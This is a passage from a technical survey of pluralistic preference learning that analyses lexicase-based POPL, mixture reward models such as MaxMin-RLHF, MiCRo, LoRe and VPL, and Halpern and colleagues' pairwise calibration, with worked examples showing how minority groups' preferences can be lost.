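Selection with plain pass-or-fail results does not exclude compromises. Suppose an undominated candidate passes at least one comparison, and all the comparisons it passes come first in the shuffle. The candidates left after those filters pass everything it passes, and they pass nothing more because none of them dominates it. It therefore wins or ties. Strict pass-or-fail selection can thus pick any Pareto-optimal candidate in the pool and no others, though some may have a tiny chance of winning.

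Selection can be slow because picking N winners with T comparisons takes up to T × N² checks. In practice the pool usually shrinks quickly, so most selections use only a few comparisons. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) describes how to avoid the repeated filtering by identifying the eligible candidates directly and then assigning each a probability of selection.

### What the theorem proves about groups

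Lexicase selection is a method for finding Pareto-optimal reward functions. They are worth finding because of a theorem by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, which states that if no comparison contains an error, each group's optimal policy is Pareto-optimal among all possible policies on the pooled comparisons of all the groups. A policy passes a comparison if it gives the preferred sequence of actions a higher probability than the other. If the theorem is right, the policies sought in a search for Pareto-optimal policies include every group's optimal policy, however small the group.

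The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that another policy dominated a group's optimal policy. It would do at least as well on every comparison, including all of the group's own. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues conclude that it would then be the group's optimal policy, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The paper's formal definition does not fit this argument. It calls a policy Pareto-optimal if it passes some comparison that every other policy in the set fails. This is much stricter than ordinary Pareto-optimality. Suppose three policies pass comparisons {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} respectively. None dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal in the usual sense. But two policies pass each comparison, so none of the three meets the paper's definition.

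No policy meets this condition when the comparison includes every possible policy. A tiny change to a policy's probabilities produces a different policy that passes the same comparisons, so no policy is ever the only one to pass. The theorem is therefore false as stated, but it is easy to fix because both its proof and lexicase selection rely on ordinary dominance.

Even with the usual definition, the last step of the proof has a gap, because a reward function can do as well as the optimal one on a group's recorded comparisons without being optimal for that group. Suppose that the low-income students compare only the two deadlines, while the high-income students compare both the deadlines and the two kinds of content. A reward function that suits the low-income students matches the deadline comparisons but not the content comparisons. One that suits the high-income students matches them all,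 so it dominates the first, even though it would serve the low-income students badly.

No other reward function can dominate a group's own if the group has also labelled every pair on which it disagrees with another group's recorded choice. A rival can then match the other group's choice only by contradicting one of this group's labels. The group's labels can also cover a pair indirectly, since preferring x to y and y to z implies preferring x to z. If each pair has only one label, the condition can be met only in this indirect way.

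The proof also assumes that a group's optimal policy passes all of the group's comparisons, but a policy that always takes the best action can fail some of them. It gives zero probability to any sequence that contains a mistake, so it cannot distinguish between two flawed sequences and fails the comparison whichever one the group preferred. The assumption is reasonable only for policies that give some probability to every action and more to better ones.

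### Mixtures of two groups' views

The converse of the theorem is false, because a reward function can be Pareto-optimal without representing any group. Suppose one group prefers aid information and short replies, while another prefers other content and long replies. A reward function that favours aid information and long replies passes half of each group's comparisons. No other function passes all of these comparisons and at least one more, so this one is Pareto-optimal, even though nobody in the population has both preferences.

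A calculation that is not in the paper shows how common such mixtures could be. Suppose two equal groups disagree on ten pairs of responses and each group has labelled all ten. Each result is either pass or fail, and the pool contains every pattern of answers that the reward functions can produce.

Suppose first that the reward functions can rank each of the ten pairs independently, which allows 1,024 patterns. The dataset contains two opposite comparisons for each pair. The program applies whichever comes first in the shuffle and skips the other, because no remaining candidate satisfies it. Each pair is therefore equally likely to go either way, and a selection matches one of the two groups on all ten pairs with probability 2/1,024, or about 0.2 percent. Of 1,000 selected reward functions, all Pareto-optimal, about two would represent a group and the other 998 would mix the two groups' preferences.

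If a single feature determines which reply is preferred in every pair, such as whether the reply mentions financial aid, then the first comparison in the shuffle decides all ten pairs, because a reward function either favours that feature or does not. Every winning reward function therefore matches one of the groups, and each group wins in proportion to its number of labels.

Real disagreements probably lie between these extremes. The table extends the calculation to cases where several independent features each settle an equal number of the pairs, and includes a population where one group supplies 80 percent of the labels.

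| Independent features | Equal groups: winners that match either group | 80/20 split: winners that match the larger group | 80/20 split: winners that match the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 percent | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent | 64 percent | 4 percent |
| 5 | 6 percent | 33 percent | 0.03 percent |
| 10 | 0.2 percent | 11 percent | 0.00001 percent |

With ten independent features, the smaller group's complete view would be selected about once in ten million times. The minority is again practically unrepresented, though for a different reason than in B-REX. Its opinion on each feature is still selected 20 percent of the time, but almost no reward function in the set combines all of its opinions.

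The members of the set stay coherent because of limits on what the reward functions can express, not because they are Pareto-optimal. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues partly recognise this. They rely on the intuition that each group's reward function is Pareto-optimal when there is little noise and enough regularisation, meaning a penalty that favours simpler functions. They also suggest that two comparisons probably come from different groups if a policy can satisfy both only at a much greater penalty. However, the theorem contains no such condition.

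The limits may also be looser than they appear. POPL's experiments adjust only the last layer of a neural network, so the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. If the feature differences between the two responses in each of the ten pairs are linearly independent, every one of the 1,024 patterns can be produced by some set of weights. A few dozen features could be enough for this. A real pool contains only some of these patterns, so the actual share of mixtures also depends on the starting candidates and the size of the noise.

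How much the mixtures matter depends on how developers use the set. To personalise a system, a developer can pick the member that best fits a user's choices and ignore the rest, so one good match among 1,000 members may be enough. The mixtures matter more when a developer wants to estimate how the worst-off tenth of the population would judge a reply, because the estimate counts each mixture as if somebody held that view.

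### Tests with two simulated groups

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues first tested POPL on a version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' synthetic problem, in which the options are numbers from 0 to 1 and a hidden coin flip makes those from 0.8 upwards either very valuable or worthless. In this version, the coin flip split the annotators into two equal groups, one that liked the options from 0.8 upwards best and one that liked them least. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues changed the original code so that the same simulated annotator judged both options in a comparison.

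POPL ran with 100 candidates for 100 cycles and was compared with B-REX. Both methods adjusted only the last layer of a randomly initialised network. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues skipped pretraining to avoid biasing the reward functions towards one view. They picked a reward function for each group using comparisons from that group alone, equal in number to 2 percent of the training set.

The final POPL set contained two kinds of reward function. Both rose steadily up to 0.8, but above that one kind gave high rewards and the other gave low ones. The selection step found a suitable function for each group. The B-REX samples, by contrast, clustered around the preferences of the group that liked the high numbers best, and the function selected for the other group failed to rank the options below 0.8 higher than the rest.

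The comparison was not entirely fair to B-REX, which ran for only 10,000 steps, compared with 200,000 in its original Atari tests. When two opposite reward functions explain the votes almost equally well, a short random walk can stay near one and never reach the other. A longer run might have found both, but with enough votes, even a chance imbalance between the groups would again leave only one.

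The next test used Minigrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. An agent had to reach a goal as quickly as possible through either a top door or a bottom door, and the two simulated groups preferred different doors. Here POPL learned policies directly, without reward functions. The simulated annotators judged each sequence of moves by its regret (how far the moves fall short of the best ones available) rather than its total reward.

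The baseline, MultiCPL, was a simple extension of contrastive preference learning (CPL), which trains a policy on comparisons by making the actions in preferred sequences more likely. MultiCPL repeated the last stage of this training to produce 500 policies. POPL also produced 500, and the two methods had roughly equal computing time. Both started from a network trained to imitate demonstrations and changed only its last layer. To save time, POPL sampled 640 comparisons every ten steps and used a batch of 64 of them for each selection step.

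Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues then picked the ten best policies for each group and mapped the squares these policies visited. The POPL policies picked for each group used that group's preferred door. The set from MultiCPL did not contain the optimal policy for one of the groups.

This result is evidence of coverage, because the 500 policies included a suitable one for each group. But we learn little about the other 480 or so, many of which could suit nobody. MultiCPL is also a weak baseline. It trains all 500 of its policies with the same objective on the same pooled comparisons, so they differ for much the same reasons as the members of an ordinary ensemble. A method that explicitly fits a separate reward function to each group would have been a harder test.

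The synthetic and Minigrid problems also favor POPL because the groups in each disagree about only one question. In the synthetic problem, they disagree about whether the options above 0.8 are good, and in Minigrid, about which door to use. This is the case in the first row of the table above, where mixtures cannot arise. A test with several unrelated disagreements would be more informative, especially if one group were much smaller than the other. The 2025 revision extends the experiments to Metaworld, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. POPL has also been tested on a language model, in an experiment about harmful replies.

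### Stated limits and later work

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues name the lack of gradients as a major limitation of POPL. Gradient methods calculate which way to change each weight, whereas POPL changes weights at random and keeps the changes that survive selection. This becomes inefficient when there are many weights, which is one reason to adjust only the last layer. With this restriction, POPL can process a seven-billion-parameter reward model in under an hour on one graphics processor. But the last layer can only reweight features that the network already computes. If earlier training on pooled comparisons discarded a feature that matters only to a minority, adjusting the last layer cannot restore it.

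Lexicase selection compares candidates only with others in the same pool, so a winner can be Pareto-optimal in its pool and still be inferior to a reward function that the search never produced. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues expect a large pool and many cycles to reduce this problem, but they leave open the conditions under which the final set would be Pareto-optimal among all reward functions. They also warn that a system that caters to specific groups could reinforce those groups' prejudices.

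Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) later tried a different way to use anonymous comparisons in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. They object that POPL produces a set of possible reward functions instead of directly personalising a system to a new user. The objection is only partly fair, because POPL's tests do use a few comparisons to pick a reward function from the set for each group. But POPL can offer a user only the points of view already in the set.

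Their alternative, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), builds a reward function for each user from shared parts. It represents each sequence of actions as a list of numbers, φ, and calculates φ(preferred) − φ(rejected) for every comparison. Principal component analysis then finds a few directions w₁, w₂ and so on along which these differences vary most. Each direction serves as a simple reward function, and P3L also keeps its opposite, since people may disagree about which way is better. A new user answers some comparisons. The weight on each direction is proportional to

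exp(average of log σ(wᵢ · (φ(preferred) − φ(rejected)))),

where σ is the logistic function and the average runs over the user's answers. The user's reward function is the weighted sum of the directions. In tests on simulated driving and robot control, Kalra and colleagues report that P3L predicted users' choices more accurately than variational preference learning, an earlier method that needs annotators' identities during training. They did not compare it with POPL.

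Mixtures are useful in P3L because a user can combine any of the directions. The pooled labels, however, have little effect on what those directions are. Reversing a label changes the sign of a difference but not its square, so the difference contributes the same amount to the variance around zero. The labels can therefore affect the directions only through the average difference. In the version without identities, the network that produces φ does not use the labels either. If two equal groups disagreed about every pair, their labels would cancel out in the average, and the directions would reflect only how the recorded behaviour varied. In that case, most of what P3L learns about a user's values must come from that user's own answers.

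*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) studies a related problem in which one expert has several objectives, such as speed and safety. The expert can prefer one of two courses of action, or call them equivalent or incomparable. Even with these extra answers, the guarantees for recovering the separate objectives weaken as the number of objectives grows, and are vacuous for more than three. With two or three objectives, Drago and colleagues prove that the policies found from the learned rewards are exactly or approximately Pareto-optimal, but these policies need not cover all the trade-offs that the true objectives allow. Similarly, every reward function in POPL's set could be Pareto-optimal while some group still had none of its own.

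## Fitting a mixture of reward models

POPL does not need to know who made each comparison, but many of the reward functions it selects can mix the opinions of different people. A mixture model makes the stronger assumption that the population consists of a fixed number of groups, K, each with its own reward function. The program fits all K reward functions together. If the data record who made each comparison, the program can require a single reward function to account for all of a person's choices.

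Developers start without knowing either the groups or their reward models. They could train an ordinary reward model on each group if they knew the groups, or match each annotator to the model that best explains the annotator's choices if they had the models. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method, starts with a guess and alternates between these two tasks.

### Expectation-maximisation with three annotators

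Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply EM to reward models for language models. Their algorithm starts with K reward models and repeats two steps until the results settle:

1. For each annotator and each model, multiply together the Bradley-Terry probabilities that the model gives to the annotator's recorded choices. Assign the annotator to the model with the highest product.
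2. Refit each model on the comparisons from the annotators assigned to it.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each compare aid information with other content ten times, and each reward model is a single number, the reward for aid information minus the reward for other content. Model 1 starts at 0.41, so it predicts that people choose aid information 60 percent of the time. Model 2 starts at −0.41 and predicts 40 percent.

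| Annotator | Chose aid information | Probability of these choices under model 1 | Probability under model 2 | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 of 10 | 0.0040 | 0.0002 | Model 1 |
| Ben | 6 of 10 | 0.0012 | 0.0005 | Model 1 |
| Cara | 1 of 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0040 | Model 2 |

Ana and Ben together chose aid information 15 times out of 20, so refitting sets model 1's probability of that choice to 75 percent, a reward difference of 1.10. Model 2 is now fitted only to Cara's choices, so its probability becomes 10 percent, a reward difference of −2.20. In the next round, Ben's choices are about 1,060 times as likely under model 1 as under model 2. Nobody changes model, so the algorithm stops.

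The usual form of EM divides each person's choices between the models instead of assigning them all to one. In the first round, it would give Ben a 69 percent chance of belonging to model 1, so his choices would count with weight 0.69 towards model 1 and 0.31 towards model 2.

The assignment step works only because the data show which ten choices were Ben's, information that pooled comparisons leave out. If the program treated each of the 30 choices as coming from a different person, it would assign all 16 choices of aid information to model 1 and all 14 choices of other content to model 2. After refitting, the models would describe two opposite camps of nearly equal size, although Ben belongs to neither. A method can recover the actual groups from pooled comparisons only if the groups are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of that kind would determine them uniquely.

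Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on 60 annotators simulated by GPT-4, with 30 in each of two groups. After four rounds, it had put every annotator in the right group on each of three datasets. This was an easy case because the groups were equal in size and the algorithm started with the correct number of groups. They varied the group sizes only when they trained a single reward model for comparison. That model's accuracy for one group fell from 70 percent when the groups were equal to 42 percent, worse than chance, when the other group was ten times as large. They use the separate reward models in a max-min rule, which chooses the policy whose worst-off group does best.

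### How far a single reward lies from a group's own

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error that a single reward function makes for a group u:

‖φ* − φᵤ*‖ ≥ ε (1 − η(u)) / (4D)

- φ* is the list of weights in the reward function fitted to everyone, and φᵤ* is the list for the group's own reward function. The left side is the distance between them.
- η(u) is the group's share of the population giving feedback.
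- D is the maximum length of the list of features that describes a response.
- ε measures how distinctive the group is. It is the distance between the choices of group u and those of some other group j, minus the largest distance between group j and any group except u. For one pair of responses, the distance between two groups is the difference in the share that chooses the first response. If there are only two groups, ε is simply the distance between them.

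The proof assumes that a single fitted reward function reproduces the average of all the groups' choice probabilities if it can. Because of the other groups, this average differs from group u's probabilities by at least ε(1 − η(u)). Changing the weights changes a choice probability by at most 4D times the size of the weight change, so a gap in the probabilities implies a gap in the weights.

Suppose that low-income students make up 20 percent of users and choose aid information 90 percent of the time, while everyone else chooses it 10 percent of the time. Then ε is 0.8. If the only feature is 1 for aid information and −1 for other content, D is 1 and the bound is 0.8 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.16. The actual distance is 1.62, about ten times as large. The bound is loose mostly because of the factor 4D. The slope of the logistic curve never exceeds ¼, so D/2 could replace 4D, which would raise the bound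 to 1.28.

A group's size has a limited effect on the bound. If a group shrinks from half of the population to 1 percent, 1 − η(u) only rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The bound can depend far more on how much the group differs from the others.

The bound assumes unlimited data and rewards that are weighted sums of fixed, bounded features. It also requires one group to be uniquely distant. If three groups are all equally far from one another, ε is zero for each of them and the bound is trivial, even though a single reward function could serve all three badly. The least realistic assumption is that one reward function can reproduce the average choice probabilities exactly, because with three or more options, an average of several Bradley-Terry models is not in general a Bradley-Terry model.

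*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on prediction error that does not require linear rewards. It compares a single reward model with a predictor that is given each annotator's group. The single model's extra loss is at least 2ρK times the variance between the groups' average choice probabilities, where ρ is a minimum share for every group. As stated, this variance is always zero. The averages are taken over pairs of responses drawn independently from the same language model, so each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, and every group chooses the first response half the time on average. The proof still works if the variance is calculated separately for each pair, which makes the bound useful.

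The extra loss in the repaired bound comes from not knowing the annotator's group, so even this bound is not an argument for using a mixture by itself. In the example above, 26 percent of all choices favour aid information. Without knowing who is answering, no model can do better on that pair than to predict 26 percent, and a single reward model can already do that.

### Weights that depend on the prompt or the behaviour

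MiCRo does not use annotators' identities. It adds K small output layers, called heads, to a frozen reward model, and each head gives its own reward. A further network, the router, reads the prompt x and gives each head a weight fₖ(x). The predicted chance that people prefer a to b is

Σₖ fₖ(x) σ(rₖ(x, a) − rₖ(x, b)).

MaxMin-RLHF uses the same groups for every prompt, whereas MiCRo can rely on one head for coding questions and another for stories. Shen and colleagues then adjust the router using 50 labelled examples for each criterion, with prompts that include a description of what the user wants. For each example, they multiply each head's weight by e^(−loss/τ), where the loss is small if the head predicted the recorded choice and τ controls the size of the adjustment. They rescale the weights to add up to 1 and train the router to reproduce them.

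The table gives average accuracy on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR. All three rows use the same three-billion-parameter base model.

| Reward model | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 76.3 percent | 65.9 percent |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0 percent | 78.4 percent |
| MiCRo | 78.3 percent | 82.2 percent |

MiCRo did better on both, though only slightly on HelpSteer2, where the mixture with fixed weights did not improve on a single reward. MiCRo also had the labelled descriptions, which the other two models lacked. Shen and colleagues took ratings of responses on criteria such as verbosity, humour and scientific rigour, turned the ratings on each criterion into comparisons, and mixed the comparisons together. The results are evidence that MiCRo can separate criteria and that its router can pick the relevant one from a description. They are weaker evidence that it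 can find groups of people with different values, because the comparisons did not come from such groups, which may disagree about the same prompt.

Routing can also depend on the behaviour being compared. In *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), annotators compare short segments of a simulated robot's movement. A router takes in the whole segment and assigns weights to four scoring networks, called experts. PrefMoE sums the weighted scores and enters the total into a single Bradley-Terry formula.

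MiCRo averages the heads' choice probabilities, but PrefMoE averages the experts' rewards before it predicts a choice. PrefMoE therefore gives each segment the same score regardless of which annotator is comparing it. This makes PrefMoE a single, more flexible reward function rather than a representative set of reward functions.

PrefMoE does seem to help when the training data contains conflicting preferences. On six locomotion tasks, with labels from 100 annotators, policies trained with PrefMoE had an average normalised score of 84.3, compared with 77.4 for the same design with one expert. The difference was negligible with labels from only 10 annotators. On five robot-arm tasks, the average success rate was 74.6 percent, compared with 73.4 percent with one expert. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to experts specialising in different standards of judgment, and suggest that on one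 task one expert favoured a stable gait and another favoured forward progress. But the router chooses between experts according to the movement, not the person judging it, and four experts have more parameters than one, which could also explain some of the gain.

### From groups to individual people

Many people will not fit neatly into one of K groups. Several methods instead place each person between a few shared reference points. The ones described here all need several comparisons from the same person.

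*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses the ideal point model from psychology, in which each response is a point in space and people prefer responses closer to their own ideal point. PAL learns K prototype points for the whole population and makes each person's ideal point a weighted average of them. It also learns the space itself, because distances in a language model's internal representation may not match human judgments of similarity. For a new user, it keeps the space and the prototypes fixed and learns only the K weights.

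LoRe, from Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, applies the same idea directly to rewards. It learns B basis reward functions, R₁ to R_B, and gives person i the reward function

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(x, y),

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. Training adjusts the bases and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss is averaged within each person first, so someone who labelled 500 pairs counts no more than someone who labelled 20. This is called a low-rank method because a table of every person's reward for every response reduces to a short list of weights per person and a short list of basis rewards per response.

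Adding a new user again requires only a new list of weights. Bose and colleagues report that their method predicts preferences more accurately than earlier methods on several datasets, including for people who were not in the training data. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) reviews similar low-rank methods and cites a result that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights.

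Variational preference learning (VPL) has no groups or bases. Poddar, Wan and colleagues, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, proposed it in 2024. An encoder network reads several of a person's labelled comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden list of numbers, z. The reward model then takes both a response and z as inputs, so each value of z gives a different reward function. Training maximises

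E[log p(choice | z)] − KL(q(z | the person's comparisons) ‖ p(z)).

The first term favours values of z that predict the person's choices. The second penalises the encoder's distribution q for moving away from a fixed prior p, which keeps the encoder from giving each person an isolated region of the space. A developer can sample z from the prior to get a range of reward functions.

Poddar and colleagues found that the rewards for different values of z had very different scales, which made it hard to train one policy for all of them. They replaced each reward with the option's average chance of being preferred by that person (its Borda count), which always lies between 0 and 1. They report predictions 10 to 25 percent better than those of earlier methods on language datasets.

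### Where mixtures fail

Fit to the training data is not enough to choose K, because adding a model can only improve the best possible fit. Shen and colleagues found that too few heads reduced accuracy, while extra heads did little harm at first but made the router harder to train. They suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated. On RPR, their ten heads represented closer to three points of view than ten. Three heads were at least 90 percent accurate on clarity but at most 33 percent accurate on creativity, while six others were less than 40 percent accurate on clarity and more than 70 percent accurate on creativity.

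EM can also get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that neither of its steps can improve even though a better one exists. Suppose the models for Ana, Ben and Cara had started by predicting 90 and 50 percent instead of 60 and 40. Ben would have joined Cara in the second model, which would have moved to 35 percent. His choices would then have been six times as likely under that model as under Ana's, so he would have stayed. Yet the original grouping makes all 30 choices together about 5.5 times as likely as this one does. The usual remedy is to run EM from many starting points and keep the solution that fits best.

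A better search does not help when the best fit leaves out a small group. Suppose 100 annotators each make ten comparisons between a and b, and the program can fit two models. A small group chooses a over b one time in ten. Half of the others choose a over b eight times in ten, and half do so six times in ten. The program can give the small group its own model, or it can split the majority between the two models and put the small group with those who choose a six times in ten. The table shows how much each option reduces the log-likelihood compared with three separate models.

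| Size of small group | Loss if it gets its own model | Loss if the majority is divided | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.7 | 10.6 | Divide the majority |
| 4 | 23.2 | 20.4 | Divide the majority |
| 6 | 22.7 | 29.5 | Separate the small group |

If the small group has four members or fewer, the fit uses the second model to capture a mild difference within the majority, even though the small group's disagreement is much sharper. More comparisons per person would not change this, because they would multiply all the losses by the same factor. A third model would solve the problem here, but a real population contains many mild differences, and the fit could use the third model for one of those instead.

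Some safeguards against unused models make the mixture represent small groups less accurately. Yuan and colleagues found that without a penalty for unequal use of the experts, the router relied on a single expert within 1,000 passes through the data. MiCRo has a similar penalty, which favours equal weights on every prompt. With two heads, weights of 98 and 2 percent add 0.30 more to the loss per comparison than equal weights do. A prediction no better than a coin toss has a loss of only 0.69, so the penalty strongly favours solutions that exaggerate the smaller head's share or use that head for something else.

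Basis rewards raise a different problem, because they need not be anybody's values. For example, one basis in LoRe might reward accuracy regardless of tone, and the other friendliness regardless of accuracy. If everyone gives each basis between 30 and 70 percent of the weight, nobody cares only about friendliness. A developer who treated the bases as a representative set would still count that as someone's point of view. The preference data can't be used to detect this mistake, because replacing the bases with a 70/30 blend and a 30/70 blend would allow exactly the same reward function for every person, and so the same predictions.

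Freedman notes that learned bases are not inherently interpretable, and instead uses individual annotators' reward functions to vote on the system's answers. To get a representative set, a developer could group people with similar weights and take one typical reward function from each group. VPL needs similar care because a value of z drawn from between two groups of people may also correspond to nobody.

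New users may hold values that the training population did not. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a fixed set of reward models will then fail. They propose a model that also takes a few of the new person's choices as input. They prove that such a model can remain wrong even with unlimited examples, unless it also receives information such as response times, which reflect how strong a preference is. Their proof covers only a simplified one-layer model, so it does not rule out success with larger models or with fitting new weights, as LoRe does.

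New weights cannot always capture a new user's preferences, however. If every basis ranks other content above aid information, no non-negative weights can reverse that ranking for a low-income student who joins later. Freedman allows negative weights, which can reverse it, but they still cannot represent a preference that depends on something none of the bases measures.

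## Matching the share of annotators on each comparison

Most of the mixture methods rely on several choices by the same person. Pairwise calibration, which Halpern and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead relies on several people judging the same pair of responses, without needing to identify them. It aims for a small set of weighted reward functions in which, on each comparison, the total weight of the functions that prefer a response matches the share of annotators who preferred it.

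### The definition

Suppose a set contains k reward functions r₁ to r_k, with weights α₁ to α_k that add up to 1. For a prompt x and two responses a and b, the set predicts that the share of people who prefer a is

p̂(x, a, b) = Σⱼ αⱼ × (1 if rⱼ(x, a) > rⱼ(x, b), otherwise 0).

Each function's full weight counts toward the response it scores higher, however small the difference. The set is perfectly calibrated if p̂ equals the true share p* on every pair that a reference language model would produce. It is ε-calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p*)² over those pairs is at most ε. An ε of 0.01 means the predicted shares are typically off by about ten percentage points.

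In *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, Micha gives an example with three annotators. Two rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the third ranks them B, A, C. The set gives the first ranking a weight of 2/3 and the second a weight of 1/3.

| Pair | Share of annotators | One function (A, B, C) | Set of two functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| A over C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

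The set of reward functions matches the share of annotators on every pair, while the single function is off by a third on one pair in three, which gives it an average squared error of 0.037.

Each reward function in the set can then be used to train a separate policy. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, suggest two ways to use these policies. A system could pick one at random according to the weights, so that its answers vary as the population's preferences do. Or it could show the user several good answers when people legitimately disagree.

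Random picking reproduces the shares only if each policy nearly always gives the response that its own reward function scores higher. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weak. For example, suppose two reward functions have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each scores a different response higher by 1, and the original model is equally likely to give either response. At β = 1, each policy gives its higher-scoring response only 73 percent of the time, so the majority's preferred response appears 64 percent of the time instead of 80.

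### Four theorems

The first theorem concerns perfect calibration. For one prompt with m possible responses, a table gives the share of annotators who prefer one response to the other in each pair. Some of these tables don't match any weighted set of rankings. For example, if 90 percent of people preferred A to B, 90 percent preferred B to C and 90 percent preferred C to A, the three shares would add up to 2.7. But any one ranking agrees with at most two of these preferences, so the shares from a weighted set of rankings add up to at most 2. Halpern and colleagues prove that deciding whether a table is achievable is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every table would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast solution.

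The proof starts from one of those problems, arranging items in an order that violates as few as possible of a given list of one-way preferences. The number of violations is a linear function of the table that a ranking produces. A known result in optimisation would turn any fast test for achievable tables into a fast way to minimise such a function, and so to solve the ordering problem. If each person has a consistent ranking of the m responses, the group's table is always achievable, and m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward functions are enough to reproduce it (46 for ten responses), but finding them is hard.

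Approximate calibration needs far fewer functions. About 1/(4ε) equally weighted functions are enough for an error of ε, regardless of the number of people, prompts or responses (second theorem). The proof samples k people at random, as in an opinion poll, and uses their reward functions as the set. On any pair, the share of the sample that prefers a has a variance of p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average error over all possible samples is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one sample has an error no larger than that. An ε of 0.01 takes 25 functions, and an ε of 0.0025 (an error of about five percentage points) takes 100.

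The proof does not show how to build the set, because nobody observes people's reward functions. Its guarantee is also only about the share of annotators on each comparison, so the set can leave out small groups entirely. A random sample of 25 people has a 78 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1 percent of the population.

A calibrated set can still contain functions that disagree with nearly everyone, if their errors cancel out. The third theorem limits these outliers. Let Φ(r) be the chance that a reward function r disagrees with a randomly chosen person about a randomly chosen pair, and let Φ_min be the lowest value that any single function can reach. For a multiplier b of at least 2, r is an outlier if

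Φ(r) > b Φ_min + (b + 1)√ε.

In an ε-calibrated set, outliers hold at most 1/(b − 1) of the total weight. A program can remove them and leave a set with an error of at most (√ε + 1/(b − 1))². Micha describes the same idea in terms of the Kemeny score, a measure from voting theory that counts how often a ranking disagrees with the voters.

The votes of a calibrated set's members split almost exactly as the population's do, so a function that disagrees with many people must also disagree with many members of the set. The proof uses each member's distance from the function that agrees best with the set. Only a small part of the set's weight can lie several times further from this function than the average, because otherwise the average would be larger. The members close to it also agree reasonably well with the population. These distances depend only on the set, so the program can identify the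 members to remove without knowing the true shares.

The last theorem is about learning from limited data, where a few votes per pair give only a rough estimate of the true shares. If 70 percent of people prefer a response and four annotators vote on it, the observed share has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 4 = 0.0525. Even a perfectly calibrated set would have an average measured error of 0.0525 on such pairs. This extra error, C, is the same on average for every set, so it does not change which set is best. But it makes the measured error a poor guide to how close a set is to perfect calibration.

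With N comparisons, Halpern and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the measured error of every set of k functions differs from its true error plus C by at most

√(2M(1 + log(N/M)) / N) + √(−log δ / (2N)).

Here M = 20n log(2n), where n = k(d + 1). The VC dimension d measures how flexible the available reward functions are. It is the largest number of comparisons for which they can produce every possible combination of outcomes. If the rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, d is at most the number of features.

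The bound is far too loose to limit the error of a real reward model. An error can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. The final layer of Llama-3-8B, the language model used in the experiments, has 4,096 features. With eight reward functions, M is about 7.3 million, and the first term falls below 1 only after about 39 million comparisons. The largest dataset in the experiments has 263,256. The theorem does show that enough data will identify a well-calibrated set, and that the amount needed grows roughly in proportion to k and d.

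### Training each model on the remaining error

Choosing all the reward functions and weights at once would take too much computation, so Halpern and colleagues add one model at a time:

1. For each pair, record the share p of annotators who preferred the first response. Researchers call this a soft label, as opposed to a hard label that records only the majority's choice.
2. Train the first reward model so that σ(r(a) − r(b)) is as close as possible to p, measured by squared error.
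3. Calculate the remaining error on each pair, e = p − p̂, where p̂ is the share that the current set predicts.
4. Train a new reward model to minimise the average of (e − σ(r(a) − r(b)))².
5. Add this model to the set and choose all the weights again, to minimise the squared error on the training data.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the set reaches a chosen size or its error on separate validation data stops falling.

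Every model starts from the same fine-tuned language model with a new output layer. The rest of the network stays frozen according to the paper's main text, but the appendix reports training all the parameters. Each new model takes one more training run.

In the college-aid example, 80 percent of users prefer other content to aid information. The first model ranks other content higher, so the set predicts 100 percent and the remaining error is −0.2. Step 4 trains a second model on this error. The logistic function cannot output a negative number, so the second model rewards other content as far below aid information as it can. Step 5 sets the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, which exactly match the shares of users with each preference.

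Step 4 is less reliable on questions where people agree. Its target depends on which response comes first. In the order (a, b), the loss pulls σ(r(a) − r(b)) towards e. In the order (b, a), the remaining error is −e, and the loss pulls the same quantity towards 1 + e. If both orders are equally common, the best value is halfway between the two targets, at ½ + e. This calculation is not in the paper, but it follows from the formula.

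Now suppose that everyone prefers a reply with the correct application deadline to one with the wrong deadline, and the first model also ranks the correct one higher. The remaining error is zero and the target is ½, so the second model gets no training signal about which deadline is better. If it ranks the wrong one higher, a set with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 will predict that 20 percent of students prefer a wrong deadline. Re-weighting or a later model may correct the prediction, but the second model would still not represent the low-income students, who also want correct deadlines.

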